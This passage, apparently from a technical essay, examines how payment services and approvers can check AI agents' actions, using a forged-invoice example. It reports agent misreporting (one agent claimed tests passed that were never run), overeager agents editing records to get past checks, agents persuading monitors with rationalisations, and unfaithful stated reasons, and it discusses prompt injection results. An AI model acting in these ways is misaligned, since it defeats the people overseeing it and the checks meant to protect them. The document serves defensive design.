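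One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 for each. People who saw a short description approved 55.0% of forbidden requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43.3%, and those who also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts as in the log, arranged around a statement of the combined effect, and approved 24.2%. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the statement.

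Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Arranging them may have helped further, but the effect was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement did no better than the log when the violation depended on several linked steps. Decisions also took longer with better prompts, at a median of 33 seconds for the statement and 16 for the short description. For the invoice, a statement could read "This would send €4,800 to an account that first appeared in an email received today."

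Zhong and colleagues propose moving the review to the end of the task. Their file system holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can review the actual results instead of guessing what a command will do. It still prompts the user before an agent accesses sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three remained on hold for the user to reject.

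A company could similarly hold payments until the finance manager has reviewed the day's list. This would work only while the money was still in the company's account, and the manager might review a long list inattentively, which is the problem the daily review was meant to solve.

### How much an approval is worth

The following studies give pass rates for both good and bad requests, which is what a likelihood ratio requires.

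| Approver | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| People with the exact details (Hossain and colleagues) | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 |
| People with instructions and a log (Hossain and colleagues) | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 |
| People with a statement of the effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |
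| People asked about every action (Yan) | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| 15 models with the agent's description (Kodathala and colleagues) | 100% | 70% | 1.4 |
| 15 models with a trusted card (Kodathala and colleagues) | 84% | 2% | 42 |
| Two-stage classifier, overeager actions (Anthropic) | 99.6% | 17% | 5.9 |
| Codex reviewer, overeager actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 99.1% | 9.7% | 10 |

The 1,053-tester study gives only an upper limit on the ratio. Even if the testers had approved every harmless command, the ratio would be 1.16, so their approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

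If there is a 2% chance that the €4,800 invoice is fraudulent, and blocking a genuine payment costs €20, an approval needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4.9 to justify paying. No human group in the table reached that ratio, but all the model approvers did except those that had only the agent's description.

Because the rows come from different tests, the table can't show which approver is best. Comparisons are safest within a study that gave different approvers the same requests, such as between the four prompts or between the description and the card. In the last two rows, even the good and bad requests came from different collections. The ratio of 42 is also sensitive to small errors because it divides by 2%. If the placeholder text caused as many refusals as it could have, on both attacks and harmless requests, the ratio would be about 12.

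The choice of attacks can greatly change a result. In OpenAI's own test, its reviewer refused 99.3% of the prompt injections. In a different test, which Anthropic commissioned from the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer or a sandbox and 5.83% of the time, nearly a third as often, in the reviewer's mode. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time the results appeared.

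The share of bad requests also varies between studies. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session and caught 14% of them. Yan's participants saw 18 actions, including seven that were overreach, and blocked 60% of the overreach actions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were forbidden, and people caught between 45% and 76% of those. The tasks differed too much to prove that rarity caused the low rate among Anthropic's testers, but people may well stop looking for something they rarely see. Invoice fraud is rare, so the finance manager's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

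### Errors that approver and agent share

Adding a second approver helps less if both make the same mistakes. In the 1,053-tester study, testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands the classifier missed were therefore harder for people too, perhaps because they looked more ordinary. By a rough estimate from the study's counts, requiring approval from both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed from 11.0% for the classifier alone to 10.4%.

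A model reviewing another model may have more in common with it than a person would. The two may come from the same company and have learned from much of the same text, so both could accept the same false invoice. None of the approver studies measured this overlap directly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a Claude model to check agents' claims about their own work, mostly in sessions with Claude Code. For 99 claims, the model found support in the record of actions for 67%, while a person checking by hand found support for only 36%. One agent had reported that all tests passed when the log showed no tests being run. The researchers did not try a model from another family, so they could not tell whether the checker favoured a related model or was lenient in general.

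Using a different vendor's model might make the same errors of judgement less likely, but it wouldn't supply missing evidence. The 15 models that approved the email with the hidden copy came from nine vendors. In the invoice case, any number of models could accept the forged email because its letterhead looks convincing. The approver needs evidence that the fraudster couldn't have written or changed, such as the bank details the company used last year.

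### Which decisions to leave to people

Anthropic made its classifier the default for many users in August 2026, but it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its March account, it also said the classifier was no substitute for careful human review of such changes. This advice depends on people being careful when the stakes are high, and there is some reason to doubt that they are.

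In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of those who saw a standard disclaimer at the start noticed anything odd, even counting those who were unsure. When an alert interrupted the work at the suspicious output, the figure was 25.0%. Technical experts did no better than other participants. People rated a medical task as the most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The study measures whether people notice deception, which is only part of what an approver does, and its participants were not answering approval prompts.

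More detail doesn't reliably help people catch wrong actions. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they reviewed records of what agents had done. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. A company therefore can't treat an approver's confidence as evidence that she has checked properly.

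The better reason to ask a person is that she may be able to find out something the software can't. The studies of approval prompts tested whether people noticed a problem in what they were shown, but a good forgery may have no visible problem, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer could approve it. The finance manager can phone the supplier on a number from her own records and ask whether it has changed banks. That call could distinguish genuine changes from fraudulent ones far better than rereading the invoice.

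The prompt should therefore tell her to make the call. The payment service could ask whom she spoke to and which number she used, instead of offering only "approve" and "refuse". She could still invent an answer, but she couldn't approve the payment by reflex. The check would take several minutes, which is reasonable for a new bank account but far too long for a monthly bill that never changes.

A classifier can handle most of the other decisions, and some of its refusals should be final. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Given Yan's results when participants could overrule a model's warnings, a company might likewise bar the agent from changing a supplier's stored bank details and leave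 that job to the finance manager after her call.

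## Asking the agent to justify the action

Before interrupting the finance manager, the payment service could ask the agent why the €4,800 should go to a new account. A language model can answer in seconds, but the answer is useful only if an agent making a proper payment would answer differently from one that had gone wrong. Hospitals have long asked staff to justify their actions in a similar way, and researchers have studied the logs.

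### Emergency override

A hospital can't foresee which patients a doctor will have to treat in an emergency, so many record systems include an override, often called "break the glass". Someone who lacks permission to open a record can open it anyway after giving a reason, and the system logs the access and the reason. Software that gives a company's administrators temporary control of a server often has a reason field too, sometimes with a space for a support ticket number.

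*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's logs and found that staff used override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives rounded figures for a Norwegian study that appears to be the same one. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through override, and about 45% of users had used it.

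The reasons were little help in finding misuse. Rostad and Edsberg considered an audit infeasible because the log was enormous and so many entries had a ready-made or uninformative reason. The informative reasons helped identify ordinary work that the permissions should have covered.

Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists open reports that contain genetic information. From May 2009, a hospital in Porto showed anyone else who tried to open one a warning about the law and the possible consequences. To continue, they had to choose one of two ready-made reasons or write their own. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group up to the end of 2012. People went ahead in 55% of these attempts and gave up in 45%.

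Those who went ahead gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share of 3,071 accesses |
|---|---|
| "I have urgency to see this report" | 40% |
| "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" | 27% |
| A reason in the person's own words | 33% |

One of the three heaviest users claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times. Another claimed urgency 134 times out of 137. Six of the recorded reasons were blank, although the system was supposed to require one.

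The 45% who gave up did so at the warning, so the warning, rather than the reason field, probably stopped them. Nobody knows how many of the accesses that went ahead were improper. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that some people outside the authorised group should have been in it, because people outside it made 91% of all attempts.

### Review and sanction

A reason field can still deter misuse if someone may check the reason later and punish a false one. In Denmark, according to *Nationwide citizen access to their health data*, patients receive a letter if a doctor opens their record and the system finds no treatment relationship between them in hospital admissions, reimbursement claims or referrals. Auditors also check a random sample of the logs. They find a small number of abuses every year, a few of them serious enough to lead to a sentence.

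In the expected-cost rule, the threat of punishment lowers p, the chance that a request is improper, because it deters some people from snooping. It has little effect on t and f, since anyone who makes a request can fill in the field, whether the request is proper or not.

The logging and review carry over to agents, and review may even be easier because agents leave detailed records. The sanction doesn't carry over, because an agent has no job or medical licence to lose. The company can withdraw the agent's permissions or complain to its developer, which gives people a motive to build and configure agents more carefully, but neither affects what the agent does at the moment it reads a forged email.

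Override also suits hospitals because refusing a doctor access can lead to a patient's death. The loss from blocking a proper request (B) is large enough to justify letting people through on weak evidence and checking later. For the invoice, blocking a genuine payment costs perhaps €20, while allowing a fraudulent one costs €4,800, and the money may be gone by the time a reviewer reads the agent's reason.

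### What an action reveals about its purpose

Computer scientists have tried to make reasons part of the permission. Under purpose-based access control, a user may do something for one purpose but not for another. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) describes two forms. One attaches a list of allowed purposes to each piece of data, and the other uses rules for who may do what with the data, for which purpose and under what conditions. A company could write a rule that its agent may use the payment service only to settle invoices for goods the company has ordered.

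To enforce the rule, the payment service must determine the agent's purpose. It can require the agent to state its purpose, which is another reason field, or infer the purpose from what the agent does.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), worked out the limits of such an inference. They define an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. The action need not be the only way to achieve the purpose, but the plan must work less well without it.

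Their main example is a physician who takes an X-ray and sends it to a private practice for a further test. He owns the practice, so he may have sent it to help the patient or to earn a fee. An auditor would investigate as follows:

1. The auditor lists the situations the physician could be in, the actions open to him and the probability of each result.
2. Each action in each situation gets a score, r(s, a), for how well it serves treatment. A diagnosis scores 12 and everything else scores zero.
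3. The auditor finds the strategies with the highest expected total score, E[Σ γⁱ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]. The factor γ is between 0 and 1, so a later diagnosis counts for less than an earlier one. Strategies with needless steps drop out.
4. The auditor compares the log with everything a physician following one of those strategies might have done.

In the example, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. A physician who sends such an X-ray away anyway scores 12γ instead of 12 because the diagnosis is delayed. No optimal treatment plan includes that step, so the auditor can conclude that he broke the rule.

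The other 10% of the time, the physician can't make a diagnosis without the further test, which succeeds in 80% of cases. Sending the X-ray is then right for the patient, and it also earns the fee. The log is the same whether he cared about the patient or the fee, so the auditor can't tell which motivated him. Tschantz and colleagues therefore conclude that an audit can sometimes prove a violation, but that proving compliance is "practically impossible".

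If the supplier has changed banks, an agent trying to settle the invoice will send the payment service the same request as an agent controlled by a fraudster: to pay a new account. The service could reject some requests, such as a second payment for an invoice the company has already paid, because no sensible plan for settling invoices would include them. But it couldn't establish from the request that the agent was acting for the company.

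Even certain knowledge of the agent's purpose would not show that its action was safe. An agent deceived by a forged invoice is trying to pay the supplier, and so is an overeager agent that changes the supplier's stored bank details to get the payment through. Tschantz and colleagues considered the opposite case, a physician who acts correctly for the wrong reasons, and accepted it because the patient still got proper treatment. With the forged invoice, the purpose is legitimate but the payment is wrong, and a rule about purposes would allow it.

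### What approvers do with an agent's reasons

The payment service could still collect the agent's explanation and have another model judge it. Anthropic decided against this for its classifier, which is never given the agent's own prose. It was concerned that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision with a persuasive rationalisation, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

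Anthropic also tested giving the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, and the classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. It published no figure for the drop, and because it added the messages and tool results together, the test doesn't show how much of the drop the agent's explanations caused. A version that received only the actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

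Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of the agent's explanation, which the trusted card labelled "untrusted", by removing it. This changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the 15 model approvers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But it stopped most of the attacks on a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote.

The two results are consistent. An explanation did these models no harm when they had the facts and a warning not to trust it. But it didn't help them catch more attacks or lead them to approve more harmless requests, so a service would gain nothing from collecting it for them. It can be disastrous for an approver who relies on it. The experiment didn't include real people, who probably fall somewhere between the models and the simulated approver.

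The test also used a fixed set of explanations, but an attacker could keep rewriting one until it worked. Persuasive text can sway a model acting as a judge.

An agent's description did help against one kind of attack, in which a web address used lookalike letters to imitate a familiar one. The models caught 96% of these attacks from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. The address helped because the approver could examine it, regardless of the agent's argument for the action.

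The case for using an agent's words as evidence against it is stronger. Anthropic says its classifier complements monitoring of the agent's reasoning, in which another program reads the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The classifier may catch a model that hides its intentions but takes a forbidden action, while the monitor may catch one whose action looks harmless but whose reasoning shows otherwise. If the invoice agent wrote "I updated the bank details so the payment would go through", the service should stop the payment. If it wrote "I have verified the bank details", that would be almost no evidence that it had, because an agent that hadn't verified them could write the same sentence. As in the audit of the physician, a violation is easier to establish than compliance.

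### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent can give a false reason without intending to deceive. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing a plausible continuation, and the explanation may omit what actually determined the decision. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Models often change their answer to match the hint, then give a plausible justification that omits it. An instruction injected into an emailed invoice could work the same way. The agent might pay a new account because of the hidden instruction, but explain that the invoice was due on Friday.

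Agents also give unreliable accounts of what they did, which are much easier to check than their motives. For example, one agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study claimed success for tests it never ran.

The problem extends to models that act as approvers. Without the placeholder text, Kodathala and colleagues' approvers would have refused only an estimated 2% of harmless requests, but that estimate relies on the reasons the models gave for refusing. If a model mentioned the placeholder but would have refused anyway, the estimate is too low. The researchers could check by repeating the test with ordinary text in the messages. A company that uses a model approver could test its own refusals in a similar way, by changing the detail the model objected to and seeing whether the decision changes.

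### Asking the agent to reconsider

Asking the agent to justify an action might make it notice a mistake, even if its answer is worthless as evidence. An agent that has confused two suppliers with similar names could discover the error when it looks up the name again.

There is little evidence for this. Anthropic writes that after the classifier blocks an action, the agent reconsiders and "usually finds an alternative path". But it gives no numbers, and it is describing harmless actions that the classifier blocked by mistake. RATION's prompt to reconsider made prompt injections succeed less often, but that result can't be applied directly to mistakes agents make when they aren't under attack.

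The Porto hospital's warning is perhaps the closest thing to a large trial with people, and 45% of attempts ended at the warning. Some of the people who stopped may have needed the report and got the information another way, and others may have clicked on it by accident.

It would still be reasonable to ask the agent. If asking costs 0.01, instead of the 1 assumed in the earlier example, it is worthwhile even if good requests pass only about 0.05 percentage points more often than bad ones. The question should include a fact, such as "The account in this request differs from the one in the supplier's record." An agent that had picked the wrong supplier could then correct itself. An agent that believed the forged email would probably reply that the supplier has changed banks, leaving the service no better informed. The service should therefore treat a withdrawal as useful but give a confirmation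 almost no weight.

### Reasons the service can check

The most common reason that staff in Porto wrote in their own words, given 525 times, was that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the exam. Hospitals normally record who requested an exam, so the software could have looked this up.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, built a system that searches a hospital's database for the reason someone opened a patient's record. They argued that making doctors type a reason for every access would be a heavy burden, and that the database already contains the reason for most accesses. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dr Dave opened her record. The system looks for a chain of entries that starts with the patient and ends with the person who opened the record. An appointment with someone else wouldn't count, because nothing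 in that entry leads to Dr Dave.

They tested this on more than 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System and found an explanation for over 94%. The database lacked some of the links, such as which nurses worked with which doctors, so the system inferred these groups from who opened the same records.

If nearly all of the accesses were proper, 94% is a fair estimate of t, the pass rate for proper requests. The pass rate for improper requests depends on how loose the accepted explanations are. One type of explanation applies to anyone who works in the same department as the patient's doctor, which would include a curious colleague. Another applies to anyone who has opened the record before, so a snooper who opened a record once would have an explanation the next time. For payments, the equivalent would be "we have paid this account before", which would help a fraudster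 whose first invoice was paid. The remaining 6% would also be a lot of work for a human reviewer, since in a log of that size it could be up to 270,000 accesses.

A payment service could use the same method with the company's records. It would ask the agent for a reference instead of an explanation, and handle the answer in four steps:

1. The agent names a record that supports the payment, such as a purchase order number or a message from the finance manager.
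2. The service fetches the record from the system that holds it. It doesn't accept a copy from the agent.
3. The service checks who wrote the record and who has changed it since. Anything that the agent or an outsider could have written doesn't count.
4. The service compares the record with the payment, detail by detail. Each of the supplier, the amount and the account needs support.

The agent names the relevant record so that the service doesn't have to search for it. If the agent names the wrong record, the comparison fails, and no argument it makes can change what the record contains. The table applies these steps to the €4,800 invoice.

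| Record the agent names | What the service finds | Does it support the new account? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email | The new account number, written by someone outside the company | No, because a fraudster could have written it |
| The finance manager's message, "Pay this week's invoices" | A real instruction that mentions no account | No |
| The purchase order | An order from this supplier for €4,800 | No, it supports only the supplier and the amount |
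| The supplier's record | The old account number | No, it conflicts with the request |
| The finance manager's note of her call to the supplier | Confirmation of the new account, in a file that only she can edit | Yes |

Until the finance manager has made her phone call, no record supports the new account, so a supplier who really has changed banks fails the check just as a fraudster would. A checkable reason therefore can't replace her for this payment. It is enough for a monthly bill that goes to the usual account and matches an order and a supplier record, which leaves her time for the call. Her note of the call then supports later payments to the new account as well.

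The check catches more than an alert for new accounts would. An invoice for goods nobody ordered would fail even if it came from a known supplier with the usual bank details. So would a second payment for the same order, if the service marks each order as paid. The third step catches the overeager agent that edited the supplier's record, provided the purchasing system keeps a history of changes that the agent can't alter.

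The principal's message is the hardest record to use because the service first has to verify that the principal wrote it. Anthropic notes that when one agent passes part of a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so a request that no person made can look fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear that the agent chose it. A payment service could require the message to come from the finance manager's own account, which the agent cannot send from.

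It then has to decide what the message covers. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined happened at this step. In some, the classifier treated one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The payment service would likewise have to guess whether "Pay this week's invoices" was meant to include an invoice with a new account number. It wouldn't have to guess if the finance manager had signed a grant listing the payees and accounts the agent may pay.

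## Proof of delegated authority

A signed grant would let the payment service check the agent's authority without judging its reasons. The finance manager would decide once what the agent may pay, and the agent would present her grant with each request. This is a form of delegation, in which a principal gives an agent part of its authority and the agent may pass on a smaller part. The service must then determine whether the signed statements it receives together permit a particular payment. Computer scientists were writing rules for this in the early 1990s.

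### "Speaks for"

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a logic for tracing a request back to someone with authority. Its basic relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B, where A and B can be people, machines, roles or cryptographic keys. If A speaks for B, the service may treat anything A says as if B had said it:

if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

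Under the "handoff rule", the service accepts that A speaks for B only if B, or someone who already speaks for B, says so, so A cannot gain that authority just by claiming it.

Unrestricted, this would give the agent all of the finance manager's authority. Lampson and colleagues briefly mention a weaker version that covers only certain statements, such as requests to read a file, and a company would need something similar for payments. Suppose the payment service already knows the company's own key and receives three signed statements:

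1. The company says that the finance manager's key speaks for it on supplier payments.
2. The finance manager's key says that the agent's key speaks for it on supplier payments up to €5,000.
3. The agent's key says "pay €4,800 to account N", where N is the new account in the email.

By the handoff rule, statement 2 makes the agent's key speak for the manager's key on payments up to €5,000. The payment is under that limit, so the agent's request counts as a request from the manager's key. By statement 1, it also counts as a request from the company, so the service pays.

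Every step is valid, but the money goes to the fraudster. Lampson and colleagues note that party A may never have seen a statement that it "says". The logic supports only the conclusion that "we can proceed as though A has uttered" it. In this case, the finance manager counts as having "said" to pay an account she has never heard of.

If she had limited statement 2 to a list of known accounts, the derivation would stop at the second step, because N is not on the list. It would also be clear that the derivation needed a statement about account N from the manager's key or the company's.

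The logic can also distinguish an agent acting for a person from the person herself. "Agent for manager" is a separate party, which requires the manager to delegate and the agent to accept. A payment service could let "agent for manager" pay known accounts and let only "manager" pay new ones. With plain "speaks for", the agent's requests would count as the manager's own.

### Proofs that the client assembles

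In *Proof-carrying authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) made the caller responsible for finding the statements that prove its authority and putting them in order. Their logic can express policies so general that no procedure can decide every question in it, but checking a finished proof is simple. The caller therefore sends a proof with its request.

Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built this into a web server and a program that runs beside the user's browser. In their example, a professor posts exam answers that only students on his course may read, and only after 8 p.m. A student called Alice tries to open the page at 9 p.m.:

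1. The server refuses with status code 401 and states a proposition for her software to prove, which is roughly "the server says that this page may be read in this session".
2. Her software asks for the rule on that page. The server sends a signed statement that, after 8 p.m., anyone who speaks for the registrar's course list may read it.
3. The registrar's key comes with a web address. Her software looks there and finds a signed statement that Alice speaks for the course list until the end of the semester.
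4. Her software signs a statement with her own key, adds an estimate of the time on the server's clock, and combines everything into a proof.
5. The server checks the signatures, the time and each step of the reasoning, then returns the page.

This is already a step-up challenge. The payment service could ask the agent's software to prove "the company says to pay €4,800 to account N". If the grant covered only known accounts, the software would find no proof in the company's records until the finance manager had signed a statement about the new account.

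The server rejects any proof that rests on an unsupported assumption, including an agent's opinion, because a client could otherwise assume the proposition it had to prove. The server accepts only signatures and the time as outside facts, and it checks both itself.

The server also reveals its rules gradually. A client has to prove that it may see a directory before it can learn the rule for a file inside. This would hide a company's payment rules from strangers, but not from the company's own agent.

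Sometimes a person has to create the missing statement. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes software that lets people use and delegate their authority by phone, and a plan to equip more than 65 office doors with it. Bauer's *Grey* reports that about 30 people at Carnegie Mellon University used the system every day to open doors and log in to computers. They could change who had access on the spot, including when someone's attempt to get in was about to fail.

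A payment service could work the same way. The agent's software would find that its proof lacked one statement and send a request for it to the finance manager's phone. Her answer would become a new premise in the proof, so she would have to choose how much it covered, such as this payment only or every future payment to the account. People don't always understand such choices. A field trial of Grey found "failures, misunderstandings, misperceptions, and unintended uses" (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2007, *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system*).

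For a single payment, she would want her statement to work only once. In *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues designed credentials that work once, for example to open a door. Their design also keeps a credential from being wasted when something fails. If the connection dropped halfway through a payment, the agent should be able to finish it without asking her again or paying twice.

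### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) proposes a simpler credential that needs no theorem prover. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service accepts it only if every caveat holds. Anyone who has the token can add caveats, which is called attenuation, but nobody can remove them.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message, and the code doesn't reveal the key. The trick is to use each code as the key for the next one. Starting from a secret key K that only the payment service knows, the invoice grant could look like this:

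s₀ = HMAC(K, "grant 71")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "action = pay supplier")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ €5,000")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "account is one of these 40")

The service creates the token up to s₁ and gives it to the finance manager. Her software adds the other two caveats without contacting the service, then gives the agent the identifier "grant 71", the three caveats and the final code, s₃. When the agent makes a payment, the service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₃.

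The agent can add a fourth caveat, such as an expiry time, by using s₃ as the next key. To remove the caveat about accounts, it would need s₂, which it can't compute from s₃. Adding "amount ≤ €50,000" wouldn't raise the limit, because the €5,000 caveat would still apply.

The caveats above are conditions that the payment service checks itself. A third-party caveat instead requires proof from someone else, which makes it a step-up challenge inside the token. Suppose the company runs an approval service that contacts the finance manager on her phone:

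1. The company's software picks a random key r. It encrypts r together with the condition "the finance manager approves", so that only the approval service can read them.
2. It also encrypts r under the macaroon's current code, so that the payment service can recover it later. It adds both encrypted items to the macaroon as a caveat and computes the next code.
3. When the agent wants to make a payment, it sends the first encrypted item to the approval service with the payment details.
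4. The approval service asks the finance manager. If she agrees, it uses r to create a second macaroon, called a discharge, with caveats of its own: "amount = €4,800", "account = N" and "expires in two minutes".
5. The agent's software ties the discharge to the original macaroon by hashing their final codes together, and sends both to the payment service.
6. The payment service recomputes the original chain, recovers r and checks the discharge with it. Every caveat in both macaroons has to hold.

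The payment service doesn't need information about the approval service or the condition it checked. This is safe because a caveat can only reduce what the token permits. The binding in step 5 protects the agent if it accidentally sends its request to a fraudulent site, because that site can't combine the discharge with a different macaroon.

The caveats in step 4 provide the effect binding, and the company is responsible for including them. Without them, one approval would cover any payment under the grant until the discharge expired.

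Because all caveats must hold, a macaroon with this condition would require approval on her phone even for the usual monthly bill. Birgisson and colleagues suggest extending the format to allow alternatives. The company could also issue two macaroons. The one for known accounts would have no approval condition, and the one for other accounts would always require a discharge.

Speed was a large part of the case for HMAC. On the researchers' server, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, which uses a public and a private key, took 458. The difference may matter for a web page full of images, but half a millisecond is negligible for a supplier payment. HMAC's speed matters less here than the fact that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can forge one, so an auditor can't verify a grant independently. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version without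 this problem, which would probably suit payments better.

Macaroons can also serve as OAuth tokens, with OAuth fields such as scope and expiry time as caveats. Madden (2024) describes this use but lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to adopt macaroons.

### Delegation through an authorization server

OAuth has its own standard for delegation, RFC 8693 on token exchange, published in 2020. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the finance manager, and usually one that represents itself, and asks for a new token to use at the payment service. The new token can name the agent as the "actor" and the manager as the person it acts for. If the agent hands the job to a second agent, another exchange can record the second agent as the current actor and keep the first in a nested field.

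The authorization server decides what each new token permits, so a mistake in its policy could give a later agent more authority than an earlier one had. Macaroons make this mathematically impossible. The standard also requires services to ignore the earlier actors when they decide on access. An investigator can use the nested names afterwards, but the payment service can't refuse a payment on the grounds that it distrusts an agent further up the chain.

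In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that a service should be able to verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. In their proposal, the user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues a signed delegation token. The credential identifies the user and the agent, lists the permissions and their limits, and can describe what the agent is bad at.

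In one of their examples of the last item, a text-only agent logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video that it can't process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without that evidence. If its credential had stated the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. Similarly, an invoice agent's credential could state that the agent reads email from strangers, and the payment service could then be stricter about new accounts.

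### What the proof guarantees

A valid proof of delegation shows that someone with authority permitted a class of actions, that the requested payment belongs to that class, and that no holder of the credential broadened the permission before presenting it. This holds only if the keys stayed secret and the service applies each restriction as its author intended. With token exchange, the authorization server must also never issue a broader token than it should.

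The guarantee doesn't cover whether the finance manager would have wanted this payment, so how well it protects her depends on the class of payments she permitted. The table compares two grants, both for payments of up to €5,000.

| €4,800 payment | Grant limited by amount only | Grant also limited to a signed list of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice, usual account | Allowed | Allowed |
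| Forged invoice, new account | Allowed | Refused |
| Genuine invoice, new account | Allowed | Refused until the finance manager permits the account |
| Wrong supplier with a similar name, account on the list | Allowed | Allowed |
| Same invoice a second time | Allowed | Allowed, unless the grant also limits each invoice to one payment |

The grant limited by amount allows every payment in the table, so t and f in the expected-cost rule are both 100%, and demanding proof of such a grant is a useless challenge. The second grant stops both the forged invoice and the genuine change of bank details, and its list can't distinguish them. But it picks out the few payments that are worth a phone call to the supplier, without relying on anyone to notice something odd.

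Surapani and colleagues separate the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where information came from, and say that a service should consult both before it allows an action. The first grant fails because the service checks only the authority. Under the second grant, the service also checks the account number, which the stranger supplied, against the finance manager's list.

In their survey of recent systems, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish information that may influence a decision from information that may grant authority. The agent can learn from the email that €4,800 is due, but the email can't add an account to the list.

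It also matters where the list is stored. If the caveat contains the account numbers, an agent gains nothing by changing the supplier's stored bank details, because the signed numbers stay the same. But if the caveat refers only to "an account in the supplier records", the overeager agent's edit to those records would make the fraudulent account acceptable. A signed list can go out of date, though, so the finance manager would have to issue a new grant whenever she accepted a supplier's new account.

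### Proving that a rule allows a payment without revealing it

A company may not want to give its payment service a list of all its suppliers. The agent's software could instead give the service a zero-knowledge proof that account N is on the list. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose proofs of this kind for individual requests. They start from the observation that delegation alone doesn't make a particular request permissible, because the answer may also depend on the resource, the time, the current policy and the circumstances. Their proof would show four things together:

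- The prover knows the secret that belongs to this agent's public identifier.
- The proof concerns this exact request, which appears publicly only as a digest.
- It concerns these circumstances, such as the state of the session, which also appear as a digest.
- The agent's private attributes, the request and the circumstances satisfy a specific version of the policy.

The public part also contains a one-time value and a time, so that a service can reject a proof it has seen before.

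The researchers built a prototype of some of this, but it doesn't yet cover the circumstances. In the invoice case, these could include the fact that the account number came from an email. Their model also covers only one agent and one service, with no chain of delegation.

The service might also approve one action and then execute another, which Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call a central open problem. This seems manageable for payments, since a service can pay from its own stored description, as the approval gateway does. Choosing the right policy is harder. If the policy is "up to €5,000", the proof for the forged invoice will be valid. And if the policy doesn't require the company's signature on the supplier list, an agent could make up a list and prove that the account is on it.

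### Stolen credentials

A basic macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it. Its owner can limit the damage from theft by adding caveats just before sending it. Birgisson and colleagues suggest restricting the copy that leaves the client to one network address and a few seconds. The payment service can also add a caveat that requires each request to be signed with a particular private key, so a stolen macaroon is useless without the key.

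Like any credential tied to a key, proof of delegated authority doesn't help against a compromised host or a misdirected agent. In those cases, the only protections left are the grant's narrow scope and any fresh approval it requires.

### Withdrawing a grant

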